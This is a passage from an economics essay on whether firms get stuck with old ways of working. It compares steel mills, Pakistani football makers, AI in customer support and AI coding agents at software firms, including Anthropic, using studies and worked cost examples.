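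By a rough calculation, switching costs would have to be large to justify keeping the old practices. Moving from traditional to advanced practices raised running time by about 3.5 percentage points, worth some $1.2 million a year at the one line with cost data. Over ten years, at a hurdle rate of 15 percent, that gain has a present value of $5.9 million. For a line with four crews of eight, keeping the old practices would make financial sense only if switching cost more than about $180,000 per operator. Retraining would hardly cost that much. The threshold falls to about $84,000, however, if the mill expects to close in three years. A contract covering the whole mill might also raise the cost of switching by obliging the company to compensate many people who never work on the line.

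The gain may also be smaller at the lines that did not switch. In *Insider Econometrics*, Ichniowski and Shaw (2009) note that firms usually adopt a practice where they expect it to help most, so other firms may not get the same results. If a traditional line would gain only one point of running time, switching would bring in about $335,000 a year, and a much smaller cost of switching would justify keeping the old practices.

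In a comment published with Ichniowski and Shaw's paper, the economist Robert Crandall offered another explanation. Union contracts from the late 1970s and early 1980s entitled many older steelworkers to early retirement benefits if their plant closed. These could be worth $100,000 to $200,000 per worker, enough to bankrupt most steel companies that closed a large plant. Companies therefore kept inefficient plants open, and if one line produced more, another had to produce less. Extra running time would then have been worth far less than the estimate implies. Reopened mills had often been through bankruptcy, which let them shed some of these obligations and negotiate more flexible contracts.

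Crandall's account fits the differences between old and reopened lines without invoking skills or distrust, though it also treats the firm's past as the obstacle. He also thought that running time did not capture most of the gains possible from better labour relations, and mentioned a cold-rolling mill whose output rose by more than 60 percent in under two years after a change of management. That comparison may not apply, because he guessed that the lines in the study were cold-rolling mills, but they finish steel that has already been cold-rolled.

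A firm with an older line may therefore have been right to keep its work practices. Their persistence alone does not prove that the firm was trapped, let alone that it wasted money. Liebowitz and Margolis's standard requires finding a way of switching that the firm could have used and that would have cost less than it gained. Researchers found such a way in an experiment in another industry.

### Paying workers to show that a method works

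A cluster of firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, makes footballs from panels, usually 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, that workers cut from sheets of artificial leather. The material between the panels is wasted. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a way of cutting that wasted less and gave it to a randomly chosen group of the firms. Nearly all of them stood to gain after costs, yet after 15 months few were using it.

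Atkin and colleagues suspected that adoption was slow because of how firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers typically earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing by saving material, and the new method slowed them down at first. They therefore had a reason to tell the owner that it did not work. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, reports that worker and manager ability, firm size and football quality did not explain the slow adoption.

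An invented example shows the conflict. A cutter who earns $100 a month would lose $20 a month for three months while learning a new method. The method would save the owner $50 a month in material, or $600 in the first year, so both would be better off if the owner paid the cutter $100 to learn it. But the owner relies on the cutter to judge whether the method works. If the cutter says it doesn't, the owner sees no reason to pay anything. Someone looking only at the firm's profit would see a $500 gain after the payment and wonder why the firm didn't adopt the method.

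Atkin and colleagues tested this with a second experiment among the firms that already had the technology. At some of these firms, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer a single payment each, worth about a month's earnings, if they could show the owner that they could use it. The sum was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. The payment may have worked partly by making up for lost pay and partly by giving the owner reliable information, since the workers had to demonstrate the technology in front of the owner. Two months' wages in total were enough to persuade some firms that had seemed uninterested to adopt it. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that owners who want truthful advice about new technology may have to share the benefits with their workers.

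The remedy would be harder to apply in an old steel mill. A Sialkot cutter got the money after one demonstration, so did not have to trust the owner for long. Steelworkers feared for their jobs over many years, and some had already stopped believing a written guarantee.

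## Customer support: using AI to assist agents or to replace them

Customer support is easier to study than steelmaking, because firms record every conversation, how long it took and whether the customer came back. Some firms have given AI to their support agents, and others have used it to do without them. (An agent in this section is a person who answers customers, not a piece of software.)

### An assistant for 5,172 agents

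Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and they answered questions in online chats that lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models followed each chat and suggested replies and help pages, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats and marked those of the company's best agents, so that it would pick up their habits.

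The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents got it at different times because only two people gave the introductory training and the budget covered a limited number of licences, so the researchers could compare the change in an agent's results with the results of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, about 2.3 instead of 2. They finished each conversation nearly four minutes sooner and handled more conversations at once. Customer satisfaction hardly changed, and neither did the share of problems resolved, which was 82 percent beforehand. Managers chose who went first, which could distort these figures, but a small pilot of 22 randomly chosen agents showed a similar gain in speed.

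The gain went almost entirely to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more an hour and had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, compared with eight to ten months for agents without it.

The study also found some evidence that agents learned from the assistant rather than merely copying it. When the assistant broke down, sometimes for hours, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were faster even without its suggestions. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely showed this improvement. The estimates are noisy, and they measure speed rather than whether the agent solved the problem. Still, they suggest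 the opposite of what happened to the endoscopists, who found fewer growths once they had got used to AI. The assistant's suggestions came from the best agents, so a beginner who followed them was practising good technique.

Agents with under six months in the job were also less likely to quit if they had the assistant. Their quit rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25 percent. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. If the effect is real, the assistant also raises the firm's capture share, because fewer trained agents leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that turnover in contact centres is 60 percent a year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000.

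The company used AI to assist its agents but redesigned their work very little. After three hours of training, agents did the same job under the same rules. The 15 percent gain doesn't protect jobs either, since by the researchers' rough calculation the company could have answered the same customers with 12 percent fewer hours.

### What later tools did

The assistant in that study predated ChatGPT. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and cleaner test at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave a newer assistant to a random half of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. The agents took over when a chatbot had failed to resolve a problem with a return, refund or late delivery, and their conversations lasted about eight minutes.

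Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, but the whole conversation was only 1.1 percent shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts, which Alibaba uses to judge whether a problem was solved, did not change. They were already high, with 38 percent of conversations leading to another about the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules fix what an agent may offer, and the assistant gave nobody more authority. An agent who understands sooner that a customer deserves a refund still can't approve one that the rules forbid. This result fits Espinal Maya's guess that decision authority is the bottleneck, though the trial did not vary agents' authority.

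The trial again found gains for weak agents and losses for strong ones. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Both rating effects are probably overestimated, because the researchers sorted agents by their ratings in the previous four weeks, and somebody who has just had a bad month usually has a better one next, with or without AI. Ratings of the lowest fifth with the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, so an effect of 0.81 would mean that they would not have improved at all without it. The evidence on how the best agents worked is less affected by this problem. When they used the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' conversations and answered the first customer more slowly.

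Newer tools carry out steps as well as suggesting words. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens in 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now type a request. The 64 percent reduction in time per case is far larger than the earlier studies found, which is plausible when the software does the clicking. It doesn't show how many of those customers had to write again.

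### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, became the best-known example of replacing agents with AI. After one month, Klarna (2024) reported that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

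The assistant probably got the easy questions, which would make it look better than it is in the comparison with people. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried it, told his followers that it recited the help pages and quickly passed him on. Fortune (2025) reports that he called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Many reports treated this as a retreat from AI, and IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly* (2026) still describes it as one.

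Klarna's retreat was small. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) describes a pilot with two agents, who worked from home and chose their own hours. Klarna had never stopped using human agents, and it hoped that people like these two would eventually replace the few thousand it employed through outside contractors, rather than the AI. Less than two weeks after the interview, Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025). By that November, he was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). A year later, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that shops and handles returns (Klarna, 2026).

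A rough calculation suggests that it would take a lot of unhappy customers to make the automation a mistake for Klarna. At the first month's pace, the assistant would hold about 28 million conversations a year, so a saving of $40 million comes to about $1.45 per conversation. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) earned $446 million after the direct costs of its payments and loans, from over 120 million customers. At that rate, it earns about $15 per customer a year. The saving would disappear if one conversation in ten led a customer to leave for a year, or one in fifty if those customers stayed away for five. People who contact support may be worth more than the average customer, in which case fewer departures would erase the saving. Even so, a firm that earns $15 a year from each customer can afford fairly mediocre support. The automation would then benefit Klarna at the expense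 of customers who wait or give up, but it would not be a trap for the firm.

### Commonwealth Bank and the firms that did not turn back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the decision.

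The bank has continued to adopt AI since. In July 2026 it replaced its old chatbot and several other systems with a platform built with Microsoft, which handles over two million conversations a month. The bank says the platform already resolves more enquiries from start to finish, as Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. It has also divided every job into tasks, matched skills to them and begun showing employees which other jobs they could move into. Neely (2026), in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, estimates that the bank is spending roughly $90 million over three years on the workforce programme. Neely, a consultant, admires the exercise, but a list of tasks that AI can do is as useful for cutting jobs as for redesigning them. The bank cut more jobs in 2026, among technology staff, and the union called the cuts "savage", according to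 Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

Reversals make better news stories than automation that works, so a list of famous cases will contain too many of them. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, lists Klarna and Commonwealth Bank among the firms that brought people back, and Amazon, Salesforce and Shopify among those that have not publicly done so. Salesforce made some of the largest cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce also sells AI for customer support, so it had a reason to advertise the cuts and has a reason to keep any reversal quiet. The lack of a public reversal is therefore weak evidence that its customers are content. Still, cutting about 4,000 jobs is a much larger experiment than cutting 45 or running a pilot with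 two people.

None of these firms looks trapped. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision in about a month, before the affected staff had left. Klarna could keep its contractors while it tried something else. A firm that can reverse a decision this easily may have made a mistake, but its earlier choices don't lock it in.

### What a firm should count

Managers usually see the cost per conversation first, and it is much lower with AI. The comparison should also include customers who have to contact support again, customers who leave, and what agents learn from difficult cases.

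The following numbers are illustrative. Of every 100 problems that reach a firm, 80 are easy and 20 are difficult. A conversation costs $1 with AI alone and $8 with an AI-assisted agent. Both resolve 95 percent of the easy problems on the first attempt, but AI alone resolves only 40 percent of the difficult ones, compared with 80 percent for the assisted agent. Unresolved problems go to a specialist, at $20 each. One in ten customers whose first attempt fails later leaves, and the firm loses $200 in future profit for each one who does. Each failed first attempt therefore costs the firm $40 on average, including the specialist.

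| Per 100 problems | Cost of first attempts | Failed first attempts | Cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI handles everything | $100 | 16 | $640 | $740 |
| Assisted agents handle everything | $800 | 8 | $320 | $1,120 |
| AI handles easy problems and passes difficult ones to agents | $260 | 8 | $320 | $580 |

The last row includes $1 per difficult problem for AI to recognise it as difficult. Giving every agent an assistant and changing nothing else is the most expensive arrangement, because people still handle simple requests such as password resets. A manager who looks only at the first column would let AI handle everything, losing $160 per 100 problems compared with dividing the work between AI and people.

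The advantage of dividing the work is not very robust. If no customers left, a failure would cost $20, and the first and last rows would both come to $420. They would also be equal, at $580, if AI resolved 60 percent of the difficult problems instead of 40. Dividing the work also depends on passing difficult problems on before the customer has wasted half an hour with the AI. The table counts customers' time only when it drives them away.

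If the specialists are former agents who learned on difficult cases, a firm that lets AI handle everything will eventually have to hire them from other firms. Suppose that raises their cost from $20 to $30 a case. The firm's total cost then rises from $740 to $900, and the cost gap between the two arrangements doubles.

An automation trap could arise here. Suppose the firm has let AI handle everything for some years, and any agents it now assigns to difficult problems resolve only half of them. Dividing the work between AI and agents would then cost $820, which is $80 more than leaving things as they are. The firm would break even if agents resolved 60 percent, so that is the redesign threshold. But if their success rate rose steadily from 50 to 80 percent over six months, the firm would pass the threshold after two months and recover its losses after four. The software company's agents became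 good at their jobs about that fast with AI suggesting what to say. A firm that plans even a few months ahead would therefore redesign the work despite the early losses.

It could hold for longer where the work takes years to learn. Specialists in fraud or complex tax questions are more like the loss adjusters than beginners answering refund requests, and the studies at Alibaba and the software company provide little evidence about them. Turnover also matters, because a firm that loses 60 percent of its agents a year will not keep many of them long enough to become specialists.

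### When a person makes the machine worse

The calculation assumed that an agent with AI solves more of the difficult problems than AI does alone. This assumption depends on the agents as well as the software, and it is often false.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and many used systems that nobody would choose today, so the average is out of date. The pattern behind it is more likely to hold for newer systems, because it follows from what a reviewer can and cannot see.

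Suppose AI drafts the right answer 80 percent of the time. An agent who checks the drafts corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 5 percent of the right ones. Together they are right 86 percent of the time, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86. If the AI improves to 95 percent and the agent stays the same, together they are right about 93 percent of the time, so the firm is paying for checks that lower accuracy. The agent's checks raise accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 91 percent of the time.

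The agent may not be worth the money even below that point. In the first case, checking prevents six errors per 100 answers. Checking all 100 at $8 each costs $800, so it pays only if an error costs more than about $133. A wrong answer about a lost parcel rarely costs that much, though one about a mortgage easily could.

To see how well agents at Alibaba told good AI suggestions from bad ones, Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem named in the suggestion matched the one the agent recorded at the end. The highest-rated agents used a suggestion in 19.7 percent of conversations where it matched and in 15.5 percent where it did not. For the lowest-rated agents, the figures were 40.4 and 37.0 percent. Both groups were only slightly more likely to use a suggestion when it matched. The agents may have been in a hurry, with two or three conversations open at once, and a wrong first guess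 does little harm if the customer corrects it. But a firm that keeps people to catch the AI's errors should first find out whether they do.

Zanardelli (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The human-machine paradox* by simulating tasks of varying complexity. Joint work brings the highest return on complex tasks if the person and the machine improve each other's results. If they don't, it can do worse than either alone, because the firm pays for both and gets little in return. Cheaper machines reduce this problem but do not remove it. A simulation cannot show how often joint work does worse in real firms, but this one undermines the common idea that keeping a person involved is a cautious compromise that can do no harm.

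The two support studies can't settle whether today's models should assist agents or replace them, because neither had a group of customers served by AI alone and the assistants they tested are years old. Better models strengthen the case for automation in both calculations. They solve more of the difficult problems, and they leave the reviewer fewer errors to catch while increasing the number of correct answers that a reviewer could change for the worse. But a firm that wants to allow exceptions still needs somebody with the authority to grant them. Alibaba's agents mostly lacked that authority, which is one reason why improving their diagnoses did so little to reduce repeat contacts.

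Full automation is therefore the better choice for a support task when AI resolves it about as often as the firm's agents do, when failures do little harm and are easy to notice, and when doing the task teaches nothing the firm will need later. Password resets meet all these conditions. At the software company, questions about payroll and taxes or account access made up half of all conversations, and the assistant shortened these by about 10 percent. It shortened conversations about moderately rare problems by about 14 percent, because an agent might have met such a problem only once or twice, while the AI had enough examples to learn from. A company dividing the work today would probably automate much of the account access work and be more cautious about taking the rarer problems away from its agents.

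## Software development: reorganising work around AI agents

One support agent can usually finish a customer's case alone, but a change to a program usually involves several people. Someone decides what the change should do, a developer writes the code, colleagues review it, tests check that nothing else has broken, and the company releases a new version. Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week and review 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20, the team can release only 12, and the number waiting for review grows by eight every week. To get the rest of the gain, the team has to change how it reviews, perhaps by moving developers from writing to reviewing or by letting software check the simpler changes.

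AI agents now write much of the code. These are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction along the way.

### Why neighbouring steps matter

*The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models production as a sequence of steps. A firm groups neighbouring steps into tasks and neighbouring tasks into jobs, with one worker in each job. The worker can do a step by hand, or brief an AI system, check its result and try again if it is wrong. If the AI succeeds with probability q and each round of briefing and checking takes t minutes, the step takes t ÷ q minutes on average. The firm can also chain steps together, so that the AI passes its output directly to the next step and a person checks only the final result. This requires fewer checks, but the chain succeeds only if every step succeeds.

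In the paper's illustration, a person does the first and last of five steps and AI does the three in between. The table gives invented numbers for a change to a program, including 30 minutes for each round of briefing and checking.

| Step | Minutes by hand | AI success rate | Minutes with AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the change should do | 30 | – | – |
| 2. Write the code | 120 | 90% | 33 |
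| 3. Fit it into the existing program | 30 | 80% | 38 |
| 4. Write and run tests | 60 | 90% | 33 |
| 5. Approve and release | 30 | – | – |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 2 and 4 should go to the AI and step 3 to the developer, who is faster at it. The three middle steps then take 97 minutes instead of 210. But if the AI does all three and the developer checks only the final result, the chain succeeds 65 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) and takes 46 minutes on average. Step 3 should therefore go to the AI even though the developer is faster at it, because doing it by hand breaks the chain and adds a second check.

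The chain saves time only if the AI succeeds often enough. With success rates of 70, 50 and 70 percent, it would take 122 minutes, compared with 116 if the developer did step 3. Raising each rate by two percentage points would make the chain faster than having the developer do that step. A small improvement in AI can therefore remove a person from a step, and a manager who tests AI on one step at a time may not anticipate this.

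The best way to divide work into jobs can change too. Suppose step 1 needs someone who knows the customers and the other steps need an engineer. Each person costs $60 an hour, and handing over the work takes an hour of each person's time. Someone with both skills needs no hand-over but costs $120 an hour, since the model assumes pay adds up across skills.

| Cost of one change | Two specialists | One person with both skills |
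|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | $390 | $540 |
| AI does steps 2 and 4, with a check after each | $277 | $313 |
| AI does steps 2 to 4 as a chain | $226 | $213 |

When people do everything by hand, a person with both skills would spend four hours on work that needs only one of them. The chain removes most of those hours, and the hand-over then makes up more than half of the specialists' cost. A firm that introduced the chain but kept its old jobs would still get most of the saving. The remaining $13 per change might not justify reorganising.

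The model assumes that the person at the end recognises every failure, but an error from step 2 can slip through, especially if the AI also wrote the tests. Demirer, Horton and colleagues have some evidence for the rest of the argument. Across occupations, the tasks that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and occupations whose suitable tasks are scattered use AI less. However, a language model put the tasks in order, and AI may perform neighbouring tasks simply because they are alike. To account for that similarity, the paper compares similar steps in different occupations, and finds that AI is more likely to perform a step if it also performs the steps beside it.

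### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The two groups followed similar trends before the adoption date. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

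The effects of AI tools shrink at each stage from writing code to releasing it. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), the 180 percent increase in the paper's summary. They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposed changes that wait for review) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. Releases rose by only 30 percent.

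The paper explains this by complementarity between code and the human effort that comes after it. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people at the next stage work as much as before, the output of the next stage grows by the factor

[θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ]^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the one before. The exponents come from the paper's estimate that the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and adding more code beyond that has almost no effect.

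This limit does not apply to a firm that reorganises, because the formula holds human effort at each later stage fixed and a firm can move people there. Releases are also a crude measure, because a team that publishes one version a month still counts twelve a year if each version contains twice as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or customers had not found them yet. Neither dataset covers the software that companies write for themselves or for business customers, where a firm has most control over how people review and release code.

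### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

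The order itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. By this measure, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, when output rose for all developers at once, whether or not they used AI. That rise could come from better models and automatic reviewers or from something unrelated to AI, so the full effect of AI was to raise output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level.

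Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target can encourage this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes made up more of the total, but longer code is not necessarily more useful. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is still small compared with a developer's pay.

The bigger burden fell on reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It closed the gap mainly with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. By a rough calculation, the company was merging or rejecting about nine times as many changes that no person had reviewed.

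Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one did not rise, which is good evidence that quality did not collapse. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, because a company undoes a change only after somebody notices the fault, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

The company's results are closer to those on GitHub than they appear from the headline numbers. For pull requests, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an increase to 2.5 times the baseline, not far above the upper end of the company's range. Their 30 percent figure is for releases, which He and colleagues did not measure. The comparisons also differ. Comparing colleagues in the same month excludes any benefit that reached the whole company, while comparing developers a year apart includes it. The company could also reorganise its reviewing in ways that the maintainers of a public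 project, who are often volunteers, may not be able to.

Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI software. Compared with all changes in early 2024, human reviewers by June 2026 were writing about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and just under half as many on changes without visible AI use. Part of the fall may be due to longer code rather than less careful reviewing.

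### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has handed more work to agents than most firms. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. One employee can run several agents at once, so the ratio measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve.

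Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even employees outside the technical departments would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. As a result, employees now build tools that show what their agents are doing, and they monitor the agents' progress. This "meta-work" grew from 10 to 22 percent of their interactive sessions with Claude. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

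Whether the waiting matters is less clear. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so a firm may reasonably keep spare agents and let them wait.

Output has risen by the measures Anthropic uses. Commits per engineer are about five times what they were in December 2025, sales staff close more deals, and the company processes more contracts. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or undid code written by agents no more often than code written by people. The engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so some may have adopted them just as they started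 a busy project.

Anthropic has a financial interest in these results because it sells the agents and published the study shortly before its shares went on the market. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays doubts about the company's motives and framing from researchers the Guardian interviewed. The finding that demand for beginners is falling also promotes the product by showing how much it can do, even though it may look unflattering.

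In an outside assessment, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. It discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning. If the estimate is about right, the reorganised work produces faster progress as well as more code. Five times the commits alongside twice the rate of progress would also fit the pattern on GitHub, where gains shrink on the way to the final product, although AI progress also depends on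 computing power.

### Do these firms count against the trap?

An automation trap requires that a firm has no profitable step to take, but both companies reorganised within about a year. Where the gain is large and shows up within months, managers seem to find the steps without help. The software company rebuilt its review process while output was rising, and Anthropic moved people to new work. When AI took over writing short texts for Anthropic's website, the team that had written them began writing instructions and tests for Claude.

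Neither firm is typical. The software company does not limit its developers' AI budgets, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Anthropic is young and growing fast, so it can easily offer another job to someone whose work has disappeared, which General Motors could not do in 1991. In this respect the two firms resemble the newly built steel lines, which also adopted new practices readily.

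The software company's central program dates from 2012. In code repositories started before 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 12 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44 percent in newer repositories. Earlier choices evidently reduce the benefit of AI today, though the newer repositories also use more modern programming languages. This slows change, but it is not a trap, because the company can profit from AI in its new code while it decides what to do with the old code.

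Much of what the two companies did was also plain automation, with AI reviewers taking over work that people had done. The gain came from combining this with new duties for the people who remained. In software, automation has so far tended to lead to redesign, whereas in the trap argument it is an obstacle to it. The danger is longer-term, because it is unclear where the next experienced developers will come from.

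### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's new technical staff and from 21 to 14 percent of all its technical staff. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's study by 腾讯科技, adds that in April 2026 about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

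These are shares of a growing total. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Anthropic tripled in size. Even if its technical departments had only doubled, they would employ a third more juniors than before. Anthropic has mainly been adding experienced people faster than juniors, and it can do so because other firms trained those experienced people. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), its customers also describe few layoffs but less hiring.

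If most firms did the same, the industry would train too few people, as in the model of Afrouzi and colleagues. Suppose an industry needs 1,000 senior developers, of whom 5 percent leave each year. It hires 100 juniors a year, and half of them become senior after five years, just enough to replace those who leave. If firms cut junior hiring by two thirds, the number of seniors stays the same for five years. After another ten years it is down by about a quarter, and in the long run by two thirds. Each firm saves money immediately, but by the time the shortage appears, the managers who cut hiring have probably moved on.

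The loss could be larger if the remaining juniors also learn less, as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did when they relied on AI. Developers also learn from one another's review comments, and at the software company people now comment on a much smaller share of changes. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some feared losing deep technical skill or the ability to supervise AI.

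However, juniors who direct agents may see more projects in a year than their predecessors saw in five. Research on who benefits from AI does not settle whether this helps them learn. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the least experienced used AI most but only experienced ones became more productive. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority. The Utrecht data end in 2024, before agents were common, so newer tools may have narrowed the gap. Both studies measure output, and a junior can produce a lot with an agent without learning to tell when it is wrong.

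### How long a redesign stays useful

The value of experts in ten years also depends on what AI can do by then. METR measures this by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in ten months.

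A success rate of one half is enough to change how a firm divides the work if checking is quick. At that rate, a task needs two attempts on average. If checking each attempt at a 27-hour task takes two hours, the firm's staff spend four hours in total. If each check takes 14 hours, they spend 28, which is longer than doing the task themselves. Longer time horizons therefore help most where tests or a quick look can show whether the work is right.

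Fast progress can also make it sensible to put off a redesign. Suppose reorganising a department costs $500,000 and then brings in $100,000 a month until a new model changes the best division of work. If that happens once a year, each redesign earns a net $700,000. If it happens every four months, each one loses $100,000, and the firm should keep its old arrangement or wait for a cheaper way to change it. The firm would look trapped to an outsider, although its history plays no part in the decision. Fast progress reduces the return on investments in skill most, because in the single-firm example such an investment broke even only if the advantage lasted about ten years.

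Some parts of a redesign outlast the model they were made for. Good tests and clear descriptions of what a program should do are as useful for the next model as for the present one. Human judgement may also stay useful for a while. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that firms will need people to choose what to build and judge the result for longer than they need them to write code. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

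A firm has a reason to train juniors in judgement now if it expects judgement to stay scarce for a decade and can keep enough of them, but not if it expects AI to catch up within three years. In the invented industry, the shortage of senior developers begins five years after firms stop hiring. At METR's current rate, there would be nearly 17 more doublings in that time. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, so a firm that cuts junior hiring today is betting on it with little evidence either way.

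## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about firms' choices

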